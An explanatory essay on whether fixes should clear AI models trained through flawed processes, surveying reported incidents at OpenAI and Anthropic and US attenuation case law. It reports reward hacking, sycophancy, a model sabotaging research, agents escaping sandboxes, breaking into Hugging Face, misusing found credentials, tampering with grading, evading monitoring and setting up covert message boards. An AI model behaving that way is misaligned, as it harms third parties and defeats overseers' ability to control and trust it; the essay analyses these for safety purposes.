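# When later fixes should clear an AI model trained through a flawed or unsafe process

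## What makes a training process flawed, and what does it mean to clear a model?

Companies that train large AI models on data and practice tasks sometimes learn afterwards that part of the training went wrong. For example, a batch of data may turn out to be corrupt, a scoring program may have been giving full marks for cheating, or a team may have copied books it had no right to copy. By then the company has a working model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer usually attempts some remediation, meaning anything it does to make the model acceptable after finding a flaw. Clearing the model means deciding that people may use it for a stated purpose despite the flaw in its training.

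Whether to clear a model depends on how the flaw got into the model and what the remedy did to it. Both depend on how developers make models.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for any input. Training adjusts the weights. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual sequence as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and a final stage that often uses reinforcement learning (RL).

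In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, cut into words and parts of words called tokens. They adjust the weights to maximise the total log-probability the model assigns to each token given those before it, which makes the model better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

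Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, selected set of examples, each pairing an instruction with a good response. Sometimes the model learns little more than the form of the examples. Verma's team fine-tuned a model on thousands of records in which a person ran a search, judged the results inadequate and searched again. The model's output came to look like the records, but when given a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

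In RL, the model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or checks a sum, or it may be another model trained to predict what people prefer. A task together with its grader is an RL environment. As Verma stresses, RL can reinforce only what already turns up in the model's attempts. Likewise, it can't penalize a bad habit that never appears during training. These limits matter a good deal for later repairs.

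During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given point, and two checkpoints from the same run can behave differently. One test placed Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, partway through a task in which someone had already begun to sabotage research. An earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, an online digest of the company's documentation.

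The stages also repeat. Verma notes that the makers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, fine-tuned it, applied RL, fine-tuned it again on its own best outputs and then applied RL again. A flaw from one round can therefore enter the training data for the next.

### Four kinds of flaw

Training data can be unsafe or corrupt. Someone might plant documents that create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears and then writes insecure code. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Mythos Preview, describes how a model can also learn the wrong lesson from an unbalanced collection in which every item seems harmless. Because no single document is at fault, a developer cannot fix that problem by deleting one.

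Graders can reward cheating. Suppose an environment asks for a program that sorts any list, and the grader tests it on three lists. A program that only stores the three right answers gets full marks. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. RL adjusts the model based on the score alone, so it strengthens reward hacking as readily as honest work. The problem may not show up in the developer's own charts. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Bad behaviour learned on some tasks can also spread to others. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

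A training process can be flawed because one of its safeguards fails. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behavior. Developers try to hide it from the code that scores the model during training, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that reassures developers rather than informing them. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the scoring code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Even if such an error doesn't change how the model behaves, it can do harm by making the chain of thought less useful for checking that behavior. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also criticizes the company, arguing that a developer that makes such a mistake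 more than once cannot be confident that its training goes to plan.

Finally, the developer can break a law or one of its own rules. It might download pirated books for pretraining, or add an environment to a training run without the review that company policy requires. The flaw is in the developer's conduct, so the resulting weights may be harmless, and testing the model may not reveal the violation.

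One event can belong to several of these kinds. For example, a leaked chain of thought breaks a safeguard and usually a company policy.

### Four kinds of remedy

Some remedies leave the model's weights unchanged and add a safeguard around the model, such as a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic fitted its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Such safeguards are quick to add and just as easy to remove. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside testers of cyber abilities work with models whose safeguards the company has deliberately reduced. Those testers may encounter whatever the model would do without the filter.

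Further training changes the weights, but it starts from the weights that carry the flaw. The developer adds examples of good conduct or new environments that penalise bad conduct. In RL, a grader can penalise bad behaviour only if it occurs during training. Anthropic partly got round this with Mythos Preview by writing the misdeed into the start of some practice tasks, so that the model trained on admitting the problem and not making it worse. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, often works by further training too.

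In a rollback, the developer discards recent training and resumes from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of RL after signs of reward hacking. A rollback removes everything the model learned in the discarded training, both good and bad. The developer needs a checkpoint from before the problem began and has to know fairly precisely when that was. The developer also has to change the environments, or the model will learn the same behavior again when training resumes.

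The most drastic remedy is to scrap the model and train a new one from scratch. IAPP's *Explaining model disgorgement*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, calls this destruction. It uses "disgorgement" to mean removing the bad data and its effects from the existing model, as if the developer had never used them, and acknowledges that this can be difficult or even impossible.

Training a new model from scratch costs far more than fixing the old one, and it may not remove the flaw completely. Developers often fine-tune new models on text that older models wrote, as Anthropic did early in the training of Mythos Preview. Those older models had been trained on the text of still older ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. A developer could therefore discard a flawed model and still pass part of the flaw to its successor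 through the training data.

### Disposition and behaviour

After any of these remedies, a developer wants to know what the model is disposed to do. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions hold now. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis mentions the irascible man, who would become angry if provoked. He is still irascible at breakfast, when nobody is provoking him, but a guest who has met him only at breakfast may think he is calm.

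Many philosophers think it is too simple to say that a thing has a disposition if it would act a certain way under certain conditions. By that definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains the problem. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive the blow, yet most people would still call it fragile; the packing prevents the break without changing the glass. The definition can also count a styrofoam dish as fragile when it isn't. If someone who hates the sound of struck styrofoam is standing by, ready to tear the dish apart, it will end up broken when struck.

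Some philosophers defend the simple definition. They say the wrapped glass has lost the disposition to break when struck, and has only a disposition to break when struck without its packing. The dispute makes little difference to anyone deciding whether to ship the glass, because on either view they need to know whether the packing will stay on.

A safeguard around a model is like packing around a glass, which protects the glass but leaves it fragile. Further training is harder to classify. Lewis observes that dispositions come and go and that people can cause this. For example, a glassblower can make glass less fragile by annealing it, which means heating it and cooling it slowly. Further training might similarly weaken a model's bad disposition, or it might only mask the disposition until the model meets unfamiliar conditions, and we can find out which only by experiment.

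A good test result is not enough to clear a model, because different dispositions can produce it. Suppose a coding model that once learned to cheat now passes a hundred programming tests honestly after remediation. It may be disposed to solve the problems it is given, or to do whatever the grader scores highest, which under a strict grader also means solving them honestly. If it has the second disposition, then in work that nobody checks carefully it will write code that only looks sound.

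*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalises the point: several quite different motivations would each lead an AI to behave in ways that RL scores highly, so a high score does not show which one the AI has. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concludes that AIs that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in use. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and its author acknowledges that it leaves out how an AI's motivations might change through reflection.

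Passing a test is still evidence against any disposition that would have shown up under that test's conditions, so varying the conditions is more useful than repeating the same test many times. However, it is hard to vary whether the input looks like a test, and a model that behaves well only on inputs that look like tests will pass every test that looks like one.

### Two questions about a repaired model

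Dispositions and tests bear on a causal question: does the flaw still shape what the model does? To make this exact, imagine a second model that the developer trained in the same way but without the flaw, and ask whether the two would behave differently. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the perfect repair as an equation:

P\*(y | x) = P(y | x; retrained model)

We can grant, for the sake of argument, that a repair could make a model give each output y the same probability, for every input x, as a model retrained without the offending data. The flaw would then make no difference to what the repaired model produces.

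They then argue that the developer could still be liable, because unauthorised copying is a complete legal wrong at the moment of copying. No later filter or retraining can undo it, just as a thief who returns the goods has still stolen them. The copyright argument assumes that training on protected work without permission is infringement, which is contested, and it would fail in a court that accepted a fair-use defence. But the reasoning is not limited to copyright, and they extend it to broken licences and contracts.

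Whether a developer should keep the benefit of a breach, even if the model behaves well, is a question of fairness and deterrence. A competitor who paid for its books has reason to object if the developer keeps it, and so does anyone who wants developers to obey the rules next time. If developers can always get a model cleared by repairing it, they risk little more than the price of the repair, which they pay only if someone finds out. Lawyers speak of taint when they claim that an earlier wrong still counts against what came from it, and the word can refer to the causal complaint, the fairness complaint or both.

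Two invented models show how the answers can differ. The developer of Model A followed every law and company rule, but one grader had a subtle fault that careful reviewers missed, and the model learned to fake test results. After further training, it passes the standard checks but still sometimes fakes results on long tasks. Nobody broke a rule, so there is no ill-gotten benefit to take away, but the model is still unfit for use.

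Model B's developer knowingly trained on pirated textbooks. When this came out, it bought licensed copies and retrained. Suppose the new model is identical to one the developer would have built had it bought the books at the outset. The piracy then has no remaining causal effect on the model itself. But it let the developer start selling its first version a year before its rivals, and the company still has the customers and revenue it gained that year. Testing Model B can't settle whether the company should be allowed to keep those gains, or the model they helped pay for.

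The questions overlap in one respect, because a breach of process can also be a reason to doubt that the model is sound. A developer that skipped its own review does not know what the review would have caught.

### Cleared for what?

A developer can clear a model for one purpose and refuse it for another. A fault may be the reason to keep a model for research. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating, and the model went on to attack simulated computer systems to finish its tasks. A developer would not release such a model, but it is useful to people who study how cheating in training spreads.

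Using a model internally is in some ways riskier than releasing it. Inside the company, a model may write code for the developer's own systems, generate training data and help with safety research, often with little supervision. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before offering it to a small set of outside customers. Its risk assessment therefore focuses on what the model could do inside the company, such as planting flaws in code or skewing the results of safety research.

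Release exposes the model to far more people and far more kinds of input than any test covers. If the developer publishes the weights, safeguards outside the model can't count toward clearing it, because anyone can run the model without them.

Developers can also use a model's outputs to train later models, and clearing it for that use should be a separate decision. A filter that makes a flawed model tolerable for customers doesn't protect a later model unless someone also applies it to the training text, and even then it may miss a fault that no single output reveals. The fairness question also extends to later models. If Model B's developer had trained a successor on the first version's answers before anyone discovered the piracy, the successor would have partly benefited from the stolen textbooks without being trained on them directly.

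## What have AI companies done after finding a flaw in training?

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic and date from April 2025 to September 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and they choose which flaws to publish.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

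OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to the rewards used in RL. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Its early assessment was that this reward, together with other changes that had each looked helpful alone, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

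Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the update and liked it. However, OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for the same kind of ratings, so the trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. The company released the update and later called that decision wrong.

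By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring. That night the company edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The edit quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company went back to the older version because that version's behaviour was more balanced. OpenAI had not repaired anything, so it didn't need to prove that a repair had worked. But going back to an earlier version removes only what the update added. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). That score may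 not belong to the exact version restored in 2025. OpenAI's stated reasons for the withdrawal were commercial. *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports them as improvements in newer models and the fact that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

A less serious case shows that a bad reward can have effects after the developer removes it. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The company found that a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the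 reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026, midway through Mythos Preview's RL training, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had carried the habit over from environments that did mention one. It was also piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

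These signs of reward hacking led Anthropic to discard three days of training and change the environments. The case for continuing with the model was therefore that its history no longer included the training that taught the bad habits. That argument works only if the developer notices the problem early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to reward hack until late in training, when a rollback would have discarded much more.

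By spring Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and staff could not keep up with the repairs. The company also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software and the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

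Certifying environments could protect later training, but it could not undo what a model had already learned from a faulty one, and Anthropic describes no second rollback to do that. The new process also missed some flawed environments. Others triggered correct warnings that human reviewers sometimes dismissed as false alarms, which left those environments in training too long. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

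In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments were part of the cause. It paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect models that try to escape or aggressively probe their surroundings. By the end of August it had resumed most RL, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

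Anthropic paused some training mainly to improve containment. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company said it wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which models work. Those measures reduce the chance that a model does damage during training, whatever its disposition.

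### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic trained a model on 80 exploitable environments to find out how much harm such flaws can do. The model was comparable in size and ability to those in its Opus line, and the environments were real. In some, a model had already cheated during at least one actual training run. In the rest, Anthropic's reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

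Anthropic then placed the model in simulations based partly on that summer's security incidents. Another AI model imitated the computer systems so that nothing real could be harmed. The trained model showed a strong drive to score highly. It attacked simulated systems, interfered with its own grading, tried to get around monitoring, and gave dangerous advice when it expected a grader to reward this.

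Anthropic reran the cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before its training on the 80 environments, and on several publicly available Claude models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The company concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of potentially harmful actions to complete a task.

Comparing the model with its earlier version is more informative than comparing it with the public models, because the two versions differ only in the added training, while the public models differ in many other ways. The public comparison is still of practical use, since some production models had also trained in flawed environments and still behaved better. Cheating was possible in every environment in the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce severe misbehaviour, but not how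 much harm one or two flawed environments that were missed would do in a large and mostly sound training run.

### The model that OpenAI quarantined

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began RL on several research models that it did not plan to release, including one it calls Internal Model 1. In July, copies of this model were working as agents in a cybersecurity test, using software tools to work through tasks on their own. The agents escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to find answers to the test, and some of the tasks may have been impossible to solve honestly.

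OpenAI then reviewed the training records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. The most serious kinds of forbidden communication between agents also became more common as the run went on. Sometimes these methods earned a high score, so RL reinforced them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a reward.

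OpenAI found these trends only in hindsight, but its staff had seen individual signs earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and the responders on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported the missed warnings.

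In early July, OpenAI tried to fix a problem with its agents by repairing the systems around them, without changing the model. After the agents' activity brought down an internal software service, the security team rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' stolen credentials and blocked the routes they had used. Cybersecurity tests with the same model resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. The people leading the response did not yet understand what the message board meant, so they treated the episode as a security fault and had no reason to examine the model's training.

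OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. By July 23, it had shut down work with the whole family of research models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of Internal Model 1 and models derived from it. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. On July 29, the company found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which suggests that it can be hard to find every copy of a model in a large research organisation.

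OpenAI quarantined the weights and did not destroy them. In its technical report on the incident, the company says it moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and decides whether to re-enable models one use at a time, under restrictions and monitoring.

### GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use

A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the break-in. OpenAI attributes the main attack to Internal Model 1, but Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits, ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI released Sol to the general public on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), during the incident and before the company knew about it.

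OpenAI did not withdraw Sol. The model was still in use on November 24, when *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that the company planned to retire it during the rollout of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) gives the retirement date as December 23.

OpenAI defends its commercial models by saying that customers get them with protections that the test had left out. After the incident, it built a new test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it while working on the same kind of cybersecurity task. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI also tried having a second model review risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the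 dangerous ones in the records it checked.

A 100-fold reduction is large, but OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not say which model the figure comes from. The same weights behaved much worse with a plainer prompt, so the production set-up limits bad behaviour without fixing the model itself. Sol's ordinary customers always get that set-up, but OpenAI's own researchers ran the model without it in July.

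### The pause and the restart

OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously capable at hacking. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

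OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its sandboxes, extend its monitoring and test both. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, saying it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. It restarted that run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justifies the restart by citing the new safety and security requirements in place by then. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

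The pause covered some of Astra's training, but OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. In a separate test around the same time, on July 19, agents running on another internal model from Astra's family found a key left by earlier agents and used it to give themselves administrator access to an OpenAI system. OpenAI distinguishes the two models by their post-training, the stages after pretraining that it says shape much of a model's behaviour.

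That distinction is reasonable if the fault came from post-training, as the records suggest it did in Internal Model 1. It is weaker if the related model learned the tendency in a training stage it shared with Astra. Besides considering ancestry, OpenAI ran tests on Astra that it had based on the incident.

### Which flaws led to which remedy

Companies sometimes used more drastic remedies for less serious behaviour. OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered people, yet kept selling Sol, a model that had helped to break into another company. Developers gave up weights they could lose with comparatively little disruption. GPT-4o had a working predecessor, Mythos Preview lost three days of training, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used Internal Model 1. Withdrawing Sol would have removed a new flagship product. But Sol played a smaller part in the break-in, and its customers had more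 protection. Those facts could also justify keeping it, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the disruption of withdrawing it mattered.

When a fault was spread across many environments or rewards, the companies mostly changed future training. Anthropic repaired its environments, and OpenAI began adding graders that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken. OpenAI said it was already building many of these improvements into its next generation of models. Such changes do little for a model already in use unless the developer also trains that model further.

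For models already in use, both companies relied on safeguards outside the models themselves. OpenAI pointed to Sol's production set-up. Anthropic continued to give selected partners access to Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the summer's incidents, without its cyber safeguards. It also began drafting precautions for those partners to follow.

OpenAI now plans to make some of these choices in advance. It is setting thresholds for when to contain a model immediately, correct it during training, or wait and make the correction before the next run, depending on how severe the misbehaviour is. If OpenAI waits, a run with a known flaw could continue to the end, and the company would still have to decide whether to use the resulting model.

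## When do courts say that the effect of an illegal act has worn off?

OpenAI and Anthropic kept models in use after finding flaws in their training, and relied on the idea that what they did afterwards justified it. American criminal courts have judged similar arguments since 1939. In these cases, police break the law and later obtain evidence, and the prosecutor argues that the evidence no longer counts as a product of the illegal act. Attenuation is the finding that the link between the two has become too weak to matter.

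The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. An arrest is a seizure, and police need probable cause to make one, which means enough information to convince a reasonably cautious person that the suspect committed a crime. Under the exclusionary rule, prosecutors generally can't use evidence at trial that police got through an illegal search or arrest. The rule also covers evidence that police find by following up what they learned illegally. Suppose officers break into a flat without a warrant, find a note with the address of a garage, and then find stolen goods in the garage. A judge would normally exclude both the note and the goods. Lawyers call the goods the fruit of the poisonous tree.

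Stolen goods that the police find by breaking the law are still reliable proof of a theft. Judges exclude them mainly to discourage the police from breaking the law, and make exceptions when the illegal act had too little to do with the discovery. One exception covers evidence that the police also got from an independent source, and another covers evidence they would have found anyway. Attenuation, the exception for when the effect of the illegal act has worn off, is harder to define because it can apply even when the police would never have found the evidence without breaking the law.

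### Where the test came from

The idea goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nardone v. United States* (1939). Government agents had tapped telephones in violation of the Communications Act of 1934, and prosecutors had used the calls to convict Frank Nardone and others of defrauding the government of revenue. The Court overturned those convictions, but the defendants were convicted again at a second trial, where the judge refused to let them question the prosecutors about how they had used the calls to build the new case.

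The Court held that once the defendants had proved the wiretapping, the judge should have let them try to show that a substantial part of the case came from it. If prosecutors couldn't present an intercepted call but could follow every lead in it, agents would have good reason to go on tapping telephones. But Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that a sophisticated argument might connect evidence to a wiretap even though the link had "become so attenuated as to dissipate the taint". He offered no test for when a link was that weak and left the question to the good sense of trial judges.

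In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the Court applied the idea to two men arrested on the same day. In June 1959, federal narcotics agents in San Francisco arrested a man who said he bought heroin from "Blackie Toy", who had a laundry somewhere on a street about 30 blocks long. Soon afterwards, at about six in the morning, agents went to a laundry run by James Wah Toy. When one showed his badge, Toy ran. They broke down the door, followed him to the bedroom where his wife and child were sleeping, and handcuffed him. Toy denied selling heroin but said that a man called Johnny had some. The agents found Johnny Yee, who handed over just under an ounce and said that Toy and another man had brought it to him. Toy identified the other man as Wong Sun, whom agents then arrested at home.

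Both arrests were illegal because the agents lacked probable cause. The Court excluded what Toy said in his bedroom because he spoke moments after the agents burst in. His words were a direct result of the illegal arrest, and he had no real chance to decide whether to speak. The Court also excluded Yee's heroin as evidence against Toy, because Toy's statement had led the agents to it.

A court official formally charged Wong Sun and released him on his promise to return. Several days later he came back voluntarily, and an agent told him he could stay silent and have a lawyer. He then confessed but refused to sign the written version. The Court allowed prosecutors to use the confession because his lawful release and voluntary return had made its connection to the arrest too weak to justify excluding it.

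The Court decided that judges should ask whether the police got the evidence by exploiting their illegal act or by sufficiently different means. It did not exclude Wong Sun's confession just because he might never have confessed if the agents hadn't arrested him.

Prosecutors could use the heroin against Wong Sun but not against Toy. When the agents took it from Yee, they did not invade Wong Sun's privacy, so he had no right to object. Legal taint therefore depends on which defendant the evidence is used against, whereas a fault in a model's weights, such as a disposition to cheat, is the same no matter who objects to it.

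### Why reading a suspect his rights was not enough

Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Miranda v. Arizona* in 1966, police have had to warn suspects in custody that they may stay silent and have a lawyer. Prosecutors soon argued that these warnings could cure an earlier illegal arrest. The Court rejected that argument in *Brown v. Illinois* (1975).

In May 1968, two Chicago detectives investigating a murder broke into Richard Brown's flat, searched it and waited for him to come home. They arrested him at gunpoint without a warrant or probable cause. At the police station they read him his rights, and within two hours of the arrest he admitted being at the killing. Early the next morning, after further warnings, he gave a prosecutor a similar statement. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the warnings had broken the causal connection between the arrest and both statements.

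The US Supreme Court rejected the view that a warning alone makes a confession usable after an illegal arrest. It gave two reasons. Some people do confess freely after an illegal arrest, but a warning can't guarantee that any particular person did. And if a warning were always enough, police could arrest anyone they wanted to question, read out the warning and use whatever the person said. The Court still considered warnings important, and it also refused to exclude every confession that would not have happened without the arrest.

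Judges were to consider three factors: how much time had passed between the arrest and the confession, what had happened in between, and the purpose and flagrancy of the police misconduct. The Court particularly emphasized the misconduct. It also required the prosecution to prove that the confession was admissible, so the prosecution loses if the evidence for attenuation is weak.

All three factors counted against the prosecution in Brown's case. He made his first statement soon after the arrest, and nothing significant happened in between. The detectives repeatedly testified that they had arrested him for questioning, and the manner of the arrest seemed calculated to frighten and confuse him. The second statement came hours later, but the Court treated it as a result of the first. Brown believed that prosecutors could already use what he had said, so he had little reason to keep quiet.

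Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with the general approach but wanted the requirements to depend on how serious the violation was. After a flagrant violation, he would look for an effective break in events that involved someone from outside the police, such as a meeting with a lawyer or an appearance before a magistrate. After a technical violation, such as an arrest made in good faith on a warrant that later proved invalid, he would usually accept proper warnings and a voluntary statement as enough.

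### Two arrest warrants

In *Taylor v. Alabama* (1982), police arrested Omar Taylor for a grocery-store robbery because a prisoner said he had heard Taylor was involved. They had no warrant, and the tip fell short of probable cause. They took his fingerprints and put him in a line-up, but the victims did not identify him. Then they told him his prints matched those on groceries that one of the robbers had handled. After a short visit from his girlfriend and another friend, he confessed.

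Alabama had more facts in its favor than Illinois had in *Brown*. Six hours had passed, police had read Taylor his rights three times, he had seen his friends, and the authorities had filed an arrest warrant while he was in custody. The Court still excluded the confession by five votes to four. The majority gave the extra hours little weight because Taylor had spent them in custody without a lawyer. It also could not see how a visit of five to ten minutes had helped him think more freely, especially as he testified that his girlfriend was upset. The warrant rested on the fingerprints, which the police had only because of the illegal arrest, so it could not break the link between that arrest and the confession.

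The four dissenting justices agreed with the majority on the law but reached the opposite result. They relied on a detective's version of the visit, in which Taylor asked to see his friends and the police left them alone together. The three factors leave judges a lot of room to disagree about how an event affected a person.

In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an arrest warrant allowed the prosecution to use evidence found after an illegal stop. Douglas Fackrell, a narcotics detective, was watching a house after an anonymous tip about drug activity. He saw Edward Strieff come out, stopped him in a car park and checked his identification. A police dispatcher reported an outstanding arrest warrant for a traffic violation. Fackrell arrested Strieff, searched him and found methamphetamine. Utah conceded that Fackrell had lacked sufficient grounds for the stop.

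Only minutes had passed between the stop and the search, which favoured excluding the drugs. But the majority gave more weight to the warrant, which was valid, existed before the investigation began and had nothing to do with the stop. Once Fackrell knew about the warrant, he had a duty to arrest Strieff, and the arrest entitled him to search Strieff. The majority also considered Fackrell negligent at most and saw no sign that the stop was part of a wider pattern of police misconduct.

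Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the warrant check was part of the illegal stop. Utah's database listed more than 180,000 warrants for minor offences, so Fackrell had little reason to be surprised when he found one. She also cited investigations of several police departments to show that such stops were common and often resulted from training. If so, treating each one as an isolated mistake would overlook the role of training.

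Justice Elena Kagan objected to calling the discovery of the warrant an intervening event. The idea comes from the law of accidents, in which an event breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable. Fackrell had testified that checking for warrants was normal practice. Kagan warned that the ruling would give officers a reason to make illegal stops, because many of the people they stopped would have warrants. A commentary on SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, made a similar argument about the warrant and added that the majority never mentioned the government's burden of proving attenuation.

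The justices disagreed in part about what had to be independent of the illegal act. The majority considered the traffic warrant independent because it would have existed whether or not Fackrell stopped Strieff. The dissenters objected that Fackrell found the warrant only because of the illegal stop. Alabama's warrant in *Taylor* would have failed either test, because the police got the evidence for it through the illegal arrest.

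### When a suspect confesses twice

A developer that retrains a flawed model is rather like police who question a suspect improperly and then question him again with the proper warnings. The Supreme Court has decided two cases about such repeated questioning, with different results.

In *Oregon v. Elstad* (1985), two officers went to arrest Michael Elstad, an 18-year-old suspected of burgling a neighbour's house. Before anyone read him his rights, one officer said he felt that Elstad was involved, and Elstad answered, "Yes, I was there." About an hour later, at the sheriff's office, the officers read him his rights and he confessed in detail. Elstad argued that after his first admission he saw no point in staying silent.

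The Court excluded the remark but allowed the full confession. It held that careful warnings ordinarily cure an earlier failure to warn, unless the police used coercion or improper tactics. It also considered a missing warning less serious than an illegal arrest. When police fail to warn a suspect, courts presume that he spoke under pressure, even if no one actually forced him to speak.

The remedy in *Elstad* also matched the fault better than the one in *Brown*. Elstad had lacked information about his rights, and the later warnings gave it to him. The police had no right to hold Brown, and reading him his rights didn't make the detention legal. As the Court noted, the standard warnings don't even tell people that they are entitled to release after an illegal arrest.

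In *Missouri v. Seibert* (2004), police suspected Patrice Seibert of involvement in a fire that had killed a teenager living with her family. An officer deliberately questioned her for 30 to 40 minutes without giving her the Miranda warnings, and she confessed. After a 20-minute break, he read Seibert her rights and questioned her again about the same events, reminding her of what she had already admitted. He testified that he had learned the technique in training.

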